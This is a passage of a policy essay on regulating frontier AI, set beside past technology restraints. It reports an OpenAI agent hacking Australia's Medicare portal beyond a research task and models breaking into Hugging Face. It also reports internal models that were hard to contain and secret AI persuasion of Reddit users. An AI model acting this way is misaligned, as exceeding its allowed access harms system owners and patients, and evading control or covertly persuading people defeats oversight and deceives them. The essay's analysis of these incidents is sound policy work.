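| 10²⁶, New York, from January 2027 | half as large | no duties for this model |
| US federal law | no threshold | no duties |

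At a steady rate, the run would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 20. But the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass it, so the deadline could fall before training starts. The company may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. It must meet the stricter duties while the Commission considers the argument, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

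The company also has some choice about what to count. Under the European guidelines, failed experiments don't count, but computing used to generate artificial training data does. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so this model would become a frontier model there if the company used more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it.

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as the leading American models at the time,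 which had probably taken far more computing. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices how capable it is.

### Models that stay inside the company

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training an AI model; the company only has to file the required documents. By contrast, a biologist in Britain needs a licence to study a human embryo.

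The European duties begin with pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, but they bind only companies that put the model on the European market. Using a model internally can count as putting it on the market if the model is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that only helps its developer's researchers probably falls outside the rules. A company might argue to the Commission that a model that writes most of its code isn't "essential" to any one product, and no court has ruled on this.

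California goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model evades oversight while the company is using it internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It does not have to publish a report on the model itself until it releases the model.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would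 exempt them from most of the rules that take effect at release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The best public evidence of how companies use their most capable models comes from METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. A regulator who waits for a model's release could therefore be well behind the company's research, because the model may already have helped to build the next one.

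Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. The worry is reasonable, since a description of how AI speeds up research might help others do the same. But the redactions also meant that the company whose risks were at issue decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR had read the redacted material and could say that it mattered, and it concluded separately that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. That put METR in a stronger position than an ethics board that relies on a researcher's own account of a drug trial. Unlike such a board, though, METR had no legal right to its access, so another company could refuse.

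### Pauses, pledges and a six-week delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5 but was working on other things. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

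Few of the people who signed the AI letter could have stopped a large training run, whereas the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were asking colleagues to join them in putting off certain experiments. The AI letter did help bring the risks to governments' attention. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

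Company promises have since become more detailed. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of checks on their models, with roles for outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

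Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

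The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. The postponement is shorter than the delay because Anthropic continues other research in the meantime, which can improve the later training run. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a model of events that have never happened. It measures how far the delay postpones danger, while Anthropic's stated aim was to have better safeguards ready when training begins. If the six weeks produce those safeguards, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

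Lifland is more hopeful about another of Anthropic's measures, a waiting period between finishing a frontier model and using it to develop more capable ones. The company is trying a 14-day wait. The forecasters estimate, using their model, that keeping this up throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters estimate would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period has more effect than a single late start because it applies again to each new model.

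In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can make the risks very small with enough care. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier.

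Lifland supports much of that law but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. The two mainly disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. If one extra year is enough, American companies might be able to slow down that long and still keep their lead over China. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American slowdown can last long enough without China's agreement. Neither has much evidence for an estimate, because nobody has solved the problem yet.

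### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or kept its access.

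| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email | 84 |
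| 15 September | they confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| about 19 September | the prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the hack. Australia had no statute on frontier AI. Its privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a serious breach, so Services Australia would have had to report a theft of patient records, but it did not know about the hack. Australian hacking offences are also hard to apply, because they require that a person intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff had apparently asked only for research.

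California's law did apply to OpenAI in June. But a "critical safety incident" under that law generally involves a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nothing in the published account clearly fits that definition. If something had, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI's duties under European law would depend on whether the internal model counted as being on the European market, and any report under that law would have gone to Brussels.

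*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the UN and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. No regulator appears to have penalised OpenAI.

So the enforcement gap began with a gap in the law. A stricter reporting rule would have closed only part of it. Suppose New York's 72-hour deadline had already applied, covered this kind of incident, and required a report to the victim. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Australia would still have waited 57 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. Shortening the first 54 days would require a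 duty to monitor agents while they run, which is more expensive than reporting.

European officials had a similar complaint that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might report an incident before their employer does.

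### What the United States and China put in writing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September 2026. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed in his essay. The two governments also agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not say what these were. In its account, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks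 included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The two governments have put a similar promise in writing. In November 2024, both published accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi, and both accounts affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An oral agreement described by only one side is much weaker, because either government can later deny that it agreed or say it meant something else.

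No known document from the autumn talks limits how either country trains AI models. The hotline may still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, as one did in Australia, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the American government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI's security team took almost two months to record the Medicare breach.

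### The case against regulating

Opponents of strict rules say the rules would delay things people badly need. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, entered AI because he thought it could speed up work on major diseases. He still expects it to bring enormous benefits for medicine and for people in poverty. A law that delayed those benefits could lead to deaths, as critics say ethics review does.

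*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that the US drug regulator kills far more people by delaying treatments than it saves. The page still calls for a ban on research into more advanced AI, arguing that superintelligence can be expected to kill everyone, leaving nobody to enjoy its benefits. The ban would let people keep today's chatbots and would exempt medical AI that had oversight and was not too general.

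The exemption would preserve many of the benefits, but perhaps not the largest. A system that predicts how a drug binds to a protein can be narrow, but Amodei hopes for models that can do most of a scientist's job, which a ban on dangerous generality would stop. How much to give up therefore depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. The objection about lost benefits is much weaker against the laws now in effect. California's law requires companies to publish documents and report incidents but not to wait for approval, so it seems unlikely to delay a cure by much.

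A second complaint is that regulation protects the companies already ahead. Compliance costs a small developer a larger share of its income, and a powerful regulator might come to rely on the advice of the few firms it knows well. Some critics think Amodei publicises the risks of AI to gain this protection. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes the charge but rejects it, seeing a genuine sense of obligation in Amodei's writing.

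His motives matter less than which companies a rule burdens. The $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups from most of California's duties, and a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities would mainly slow the leading companies. Embedded evaluators and mandatory testing could be more of a problem for a newcomer that has just raised enough money for its first very large training run. A government could reduce that burden by paying for the tests itself.

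American companies also have rivals abroad. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-week delay at every American company could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The historian Niall Ferguson, as reported in The Irish Times, thinks the race with China largely explains why Washington has not restrained the race among American companies. He thinks the two countries have to reach an agreement first.

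That argument is stronger against a long American pause than against all regulation. A company can publish a safety framework without losing six weeks, and better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the weights and erase the lead overnight. The EU can also apply its rules to Chinese developers that want European customers, but it has little power over those that don't. No American or European law binds a laboratory that the Chinese government runs for itself.

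Rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, just as nobody could recall PGP. The developer can then do little about a danger it missed. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from its documentation duties but not from its rules on systemic risk, so the developer has to assess the dangers before publishing.

Under the European guidelines, someone else who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which would cost more than $20 million at the chip prices above. Researchers have removed the safeguards from open-weight models for a few hundred dollars or less. Someone who did that and republished the result could make the model much more dangerous without coming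 near the threshold.

Supporters of open weights say that publication also lets outside researchers find faults and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Both benefits are real, and are a good reason not to restrict models that pose little extra danger. For the most capable models, the reply is that a government should require testing before publication, while it can still deal with one company and protect a single file. Such a rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model a few months later, but software companies and hospitals could use those months to fix weaknesses found with the restricted model, if its developer shared them.

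## Why some rules held and others failed

The seven cases differ in several ways that might explain their outcomes:

| Case | Capable actors | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of violations | Demand | Source of leverage | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on people | thousands of institutions | access to patients | low to inspectors, higher to patients and staff | high, with a lawful route | federal money, permission to sell | lost grants, unusable data | serious abuse probably fell |
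| Biological weapons | dozens of governments | weak, since a sample can regrow | very low | no commercial demand, some military | a treaty promise | none automatic | large Soviet breach, few suspected programmes now |
| 1974 DNA pause | a few laboratories | skills and materials | low | little yet | colleagues' opinion, NIH money | disapproval | apparently kept for seven months |
| Dangerous pathogen research | perhaps hundreds of laboratories | samples, secure laboratories | low until publication | low | federal money | up to five years without new grants | funded projects stopped, private ones mostly outside the rule |
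| Gene-edited babies | many fertility clinics | very little | low unless announced | small but growing | criminal law, clinic licences | prison | three known births, none since 2019 |
| Encryption exports | any competent programmer | none | high for companies, low for individuals | high | export licences | prosecution | weaker products for years, then mostly dropped |
| Frontier AI | a handful of companies | advanced chips | training visible, internal use hidden | very high | access to markets | fines, up to 3% of turnover in the EU | too early to tell |

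Rules tended to hold when few people badly wanted what the rule withheld, or when the enforcer controlled something that researchers could not do without. The severity of the penalty explains little. The biologists of 1974 risked only their colleagues' disapproval and apparently kept to their pause, while PGP spread even though its author faced possible prosecution.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, came to a similar view after surveying attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. In his account, a ban is more likely to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, and if a single body decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and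 when many parties are involved.

Encryption fits his description of a failure almost perfectly. Consent rules fit his account less well, because thousands of institutions experiment on people, inspectors rarely visit, and a successful drug can earn billions. But a company can develop a drug lawfully, and it needs the regulator's permission before it can sell the drug.

That kind of leverage can work even when a government cannot watch every violator. In 2006 Congress barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Gamblers could get around the rule, but according to Sandberg it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. Control of research money is weaker if someone else will pay. Since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and several states funded work on embryonic stem cells, and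 the field continued.

Whether anyone notices a violation depends partly on what the violator wants. Scientists usually want credit, which is how the world learned about Dr He's experiment. Sandberg thinks bans affect research more than they affect the use of a technology, partly because researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that try to obey the law. An AI company that uses a model internally to build the next one can profit from it without telling anybody.

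Seven cases are too few to separate all these causes. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because keeping to a pause for seven months is a different test from keeping to a treaty for 50 years.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a physical bottleneck that lets inspectors check compliance. Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure their nuclear material and install seals and cameras. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can find only 90, they know something is wrong without guessing at anyone's intentions. Inspectors can't track biological material this way, because a few cells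 can regrow a whole stock.

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have limits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Still, only nine countries had them when Bostrom wrote in 2019, though many more could have built them.

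Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. AI Impacts' essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain. But a data centre can train a forbidden model one week and serve ordinary customers the next, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. *Can a technology really be stopped?* concludes that with better verification, a ban could leave more ordinary AI work alone.

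A bottleneck can also weaken. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because a process that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier to build a bomb. Training methods that need fewer chips weaken AI controls in the same way.

### Inevitability

The most careful version of the inevitability objection is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, refusing to fund one route only postpones the result, because general progress makes that route easier until even a tiny effort succeeds.

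The conjecture has no deadline. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculating engines in the 1820s, and nobody finished a full-size one until 1991. Sandberg cites this as an example of the conjecture coming true, but a rule that held back a dangerous technology for that long would have protected several generations. Bostrom also says that having a capability does not mean using it. He allows that the conjecture may be false, since people might never develop some technology they could have.

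In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that governments may delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot prevent it. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart.

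Simultaneous discoveries show that invention can be quick when the preconditions exist and several people are trying, but they are weaker evidence about technologies that people are trying to stop. Even a plainly useful discovery that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould inhibited bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

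AI Impacts adds the case of nuclear power, which Americans once expected to supply most of their electricity. No American reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023, mainly because regulation had made new plants uneconomic. The rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that still build reactors use pre-1970 designs. AI Impacts argues that this happened because innovation depends on a few places with the right mix of skills, capital and law, and when regulation shuts one down, the work usually does not move elsewhere. Preventing an invention is also easier than stopping people from copying one they have already seen working.

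The essay's other examples include geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet. No general law forbids it, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Most of the pauses the essay describes have lasted about 50 years, so they offer little evidence that a ban could last 1,000, but they do refute the claim that restraint always collapses quickly. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago similarly replies to Mechanize that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

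### Competition

The competition objection is harder to answer because it applies even if people can stop. The concern is that the wrong people would. In a version that Grace reports from the blogger Scott Alexander, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow American work and the companies most worried about safety, so the reckless developers would reach advanced AI first.

A small model shows when this is right. Suppose two companies are racing, and each values winning alone at 100, a tie at 50 and losing at 0. Each company that races adds a chance *c* of a disaster, which both companies would count as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the expected result for one of them:

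| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, if *c* is 2% | 80 | 10 |
| Slow down, if *c* is 2% | 50 | −20 |
| Race, if *c* is 8% | 20 | −110 |
| Slow down, if *c* is 8% | 50 | −80 |

If *c* is 2%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 10 each, although they would get 50 each if both slowed down. If *c* is 8%, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no rule is necessary. The better choice changes at 5%. Grace similarly argues that if the makers of an AI understood that it would probably destroy the world, they would have no more reason to build it than to build a machine that nobody wants.

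So the objection is strongest when the danger is real but moderate, where it is an argument against stopping alone and for a rule that binds everyone. In the 2% case, a penalty of more than 30 for racing would make both companies slow down. If inspectors caught only half of the violators, the penalty would have to exceed 60, so even imperfect enforcement could work if the penalty were large enough.

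One legislature can impose such a penalty on companies in its own country. Between countries, governments need either a treaty they can verify or control over something their rivals need, such as chips. Trust matters too, because a government that wrongly suspects its rival of cheating will race against a programme that doesn't exist, as Soviet weapons scientists did when they assumed that the Americans had kept a secret one.

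Laxer rules do not always put a rival ahead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts says these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This example is less reassuring for AI, because Chinese developers are only months behind Western ones.

The model also assumes that both companies agree about *c*. In practice, the company most confident in its own precautions will see the least reason to slow down, even though it may be the one that is wrong.

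### Speed

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the third problem in 1980. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises his dilemma: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to choose the right controls, but by the time the effects are clear, people have acquired a stake in the technology and obstruct any attempt to control it.

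Governments sometimes act early. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. The Red Cross said nobody had banned a militarily interesting weapon so early since 1868. Governments gave up fairly little by agreeing to the ban, because few armies seemed to want the weapon. Sandberg notes that some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or blind equipment instead.

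An established industry can also lose a political fight. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to rules that made new American reactors prohibitively expensive, although no deaths were conclusively linked to the accident. The post exaggerates the role of one accident, since costs and regulation were already rising. But it gives a plausible reason for the strong reaction, which is that people could blame a company and an industry, whereas most saw COVID-19 as a natural disaster. If an AI system visibly caused a disaster, its developer might face similar anger. A government that waits for such a disaster before regulating AI risks that the first one will not be survivable, or that its cause will not be obvious.

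Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. The NIH Guidelines broadly followed this approach. They began strict, and from late 1978 NIH revised them often as evidence came in. An AI law could do the same if its thresholds expired on a fixed date unless a regulator renewed them.

People also resist losing what they have more than going without something new. *Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that most people would barely notice a halt that left today's chatbots available. The main opposition would therefore come from companies and investors whose plans depend on stronger models.

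### Technologies that few people wanted

Restrictions on human cloning and biological weapons are poor evidence about AI if hardly anyone wanted those technologies in the first place. Barnett and colleagues make this criticism of the cases usually cited as successes. Americans could give up nuclear power easily because coal and gas did the same job for about the same price. Human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and it would take decades to give a country any advantage. They think the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can, and they find that attempts to restrict such technologies have mostly failed. For example, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

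This is a serious criticism of the seven cases. Only the encryption controls directly prohibited something in strong commercial demand, and they failed. Consent rules govern a very profitable industry, but they allow it to make its product. The 1974 pause delayed biologists by a few months. Embryo editing has so far had few customers, and the companies now trying to create a market for it could make the rule much harder to keep.

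Nuclear weapons support the criticism less well than Barnett and colleagues suppose. They are uniquely powerful, yet most of the thirty or so countries that began or seriously considered a weapons programme gave it up. Sweden did so in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. Many of these countries had a powerful ally's protection or came under American pressure, so moral restraint alone doesn't explain their decisions. But a government could also use pressure and guarantees to restrain AI.

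Medical rules have held even when they blocked valuable research. Grace points to research that regulators have delayed for years, and AI Impacts reports that rules have almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Faster vaccines would have been worth an enormous amount during the pandemic, but most of that value would have gone to the public. A drug company that can collect only a small part of it has less reason to fight the rule than an AI company would have to fight limits on research from which it expects to collect a great deal.

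The record may also be biased the other way, because technologies that people abandoned are easier to forget than those that spread despite a ban. The United States, for example, worked on a nuclear-powered bomber for about 15 years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Nobody has a complete list of such cases, so we cannot calculate how often restraint succeeds.

After these corrections, the precedents still show that rules can hold back technologies of great value to society, and that strong military interest does not always defeat such rules. There is much less evidence that a rule can hold for decades against a few rich companies that expect to make a fortune by breaking it.

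### The arithmetic of partial compliance

Whether a rule that people sometimes break is worth having depends on how total harm changes with the number of violations. Suppose that without consent rules, researchers would run 1,000 abusive studies, each harming ten people. If the rules prevent 90% of the studies, they reduce the number of victims from 10,000 to 1,000. The 100 remaining violations would be a scandal, but not a reason to abolish the rules.

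The rules could prevent less than 90% of the harm, because the people who ignore them may also be the most dangerous. If the 100 remaining studies would have caused half of all the harm, the rules would prevent only the other half, which is still harm to 5,000 people.

The result is very different if one violation is enough for a catastrophe. If *n* actors each have an independent chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

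| Actors | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% |
| 200 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% |

With 20 actors, a rule that cuts *p* from 30% to 3% lowers the chance of disaster from near certainty to slightly under half. With 200 actors, the same rule by itself leaves disaster almost certain. Reducing the number of actors therefore matters as much as persuading each of them to comply, which is why a bottleneck is so useful.

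More time raises the total risk in the same way as more actors. If *p* is 3% per actor per year, 20 actors over ten years carry the same total risk as 200 actors in one year. A rule that looks adequate today may therefore fail within a decade unless *p* keeps falling.

*p* can be high even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes agents who all want what is best for everyone but make random errors in judging whether a project is beneficial. Because no agent can stop another, the most optimistic one decides the outcome. If the project's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), each agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. Agents aware of this problem can correct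 for it by consulting one another, or by acting only when the benefits look large.

The danger is hardest to contain when a technology lets ordinary individuals cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number helps only if destroying civilisation takes more of them than would remain, but no more than there were before. If one person were enough, at least one would probably remain, and if it took far more than exist, civilisation would have survived anyway.

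The figures in the table assume that actors are alike and decide independently, but real actors differ and their decisions are linked. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of holding completely and a 10% chance of collapsing for everyone, in which case each of 20 actors has a 30% chance of going ahead. The average chance per actor is still 3%, but the risk of at least one violation is about 10%, rather than the 46% it would be if they decided independently. If instead 19 actors always obey and one has a 60% chance of going ahead, the average is again 3%, but the risk is 60%.

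Actors also react to one another. Each company that obeys a rule raises *p* for the rest by leaving them more to gain from breaking it, and a violation that goes unpunished may encourage others. Shared inspectors or a shared supplier can lower *p*. The formula shows how demanding a rule must be when one violator is enough, but using it to forecast the risk from AI would require knowing how these influences combine.

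### When a leaky rule is worse than none

Sometimes a partial rule does more harm than good, most often because it stops only careful people. Sandberg describes how decades of drug prohibition failed to end recreational drug use but drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Criminals were already breaking the law, so they went on inventing new drugs and new ways to make them.

A rule that only careful laboratories follow can increase the total risk in a field where one accident could be catastrophic. Suppose eight careful laboratories each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and two reckless ones each have a 20% chance. The overall risk is about 41%. If a rule closes the careful laboratories and the reckless ones ignore it, the risk falls only to 36%. But suppose the careful laboratories were also developing safeguards that the reckless ones copied, and that without these the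 reckless laboratories' chance rises to 30% each. The overall risk is then 51%, which is higher than it was without the rule. A better rule would let the careful laboratories continue their work on safeguards, and regulators would spend most of the enforcement budget on the two reckless ones.

A rule can also drive work into secrecy, where colleagues cannot criticise it and neighbours cannot prepare for accidents. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, officials hiding a weapons programme banned by treaty blamed the illnesses on bad meat. The treaty was not the only reason for the secrecy, since armies hide weapons programmes anyway. Penalties can have the same effect in civilian research if reporting an accident brings the same punishment as concealing it.

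A less obvious danger is that rules can give false assurance. In 1982 NIH's advisers decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons because a treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union was breaking that treaty at the time. Similarly, an AI company might point to a safety framework that no outsider has checked, and a government might put off stronger measures because the framework exists. Regulators can reduce this danger by stating publicly what they have not inspected.

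An enforcement gap does not automatically produce any of these effects, so a critic who relies on one has to show, for instance, that the careful researchers would stop and that their absence would matter.

### When delay is worth having

A rule that only delays a dangerous technology can still be valuable if a defence arrives in the meantime. If the technology would appear in eight years and a defence against it in ten, a two-year delay would remove the two years of exposure. If the defence is 40 years away, the same delay only reduces the exposure from 32 years to 30. And if the rule also delays the defence by two years, the length of exposure stays the same.

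Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and says that even a short delay can help if people will eventually invent everything anyway. The order of inventions has mattered before. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. Bostrom concedes that delay does not solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

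For AI, the value of delay depends on whether researchers can make progress on safety without more capable models. Grace lists the argument that safety work is most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If so, much of an early pause would be wasted, and it would be better to slow down just before dangerous AI arrives. Someone would have to recognise in time that this point had come, and the leading developers would have to be able to stop there. Developers might also catch up quickly after a pause, because chips and ideas had accumulated while they waited.

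Delaying a technology also does more harm the greater its benefits, as the dispute over ethics review shows. Delay is easier to justify when someone has a plan for using the time, as the biologists of 1974 did.

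## What consent rules do and do not show about AI

Consent rules apply directly to AI when scientists use it to experiment on people. The best-known case is an experiment that a team linked to the University of Zurich ran on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan, but the subjects knew nothing about the experiment until it was over.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

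On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a mark called a delta. The forum bans undisclosed AI, but the researchers set up accounts that posted AI-written replies and counted how many earned deltas. For each post, their system wrote 16 candidate replies and had another AI model choose among them. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports these results:

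| Replies | What the writer worked from | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | the post alone | 17% |
| AI, personalised | the post and a guessed profile of its author | 18% |
| AI, community style | the post, after training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | whatever they liked | 3% |

A language model built the profiles by reading up to 100 of a person's earlier posts and comments and guessing their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In their instructions, the researchers told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" (quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), although no user had.

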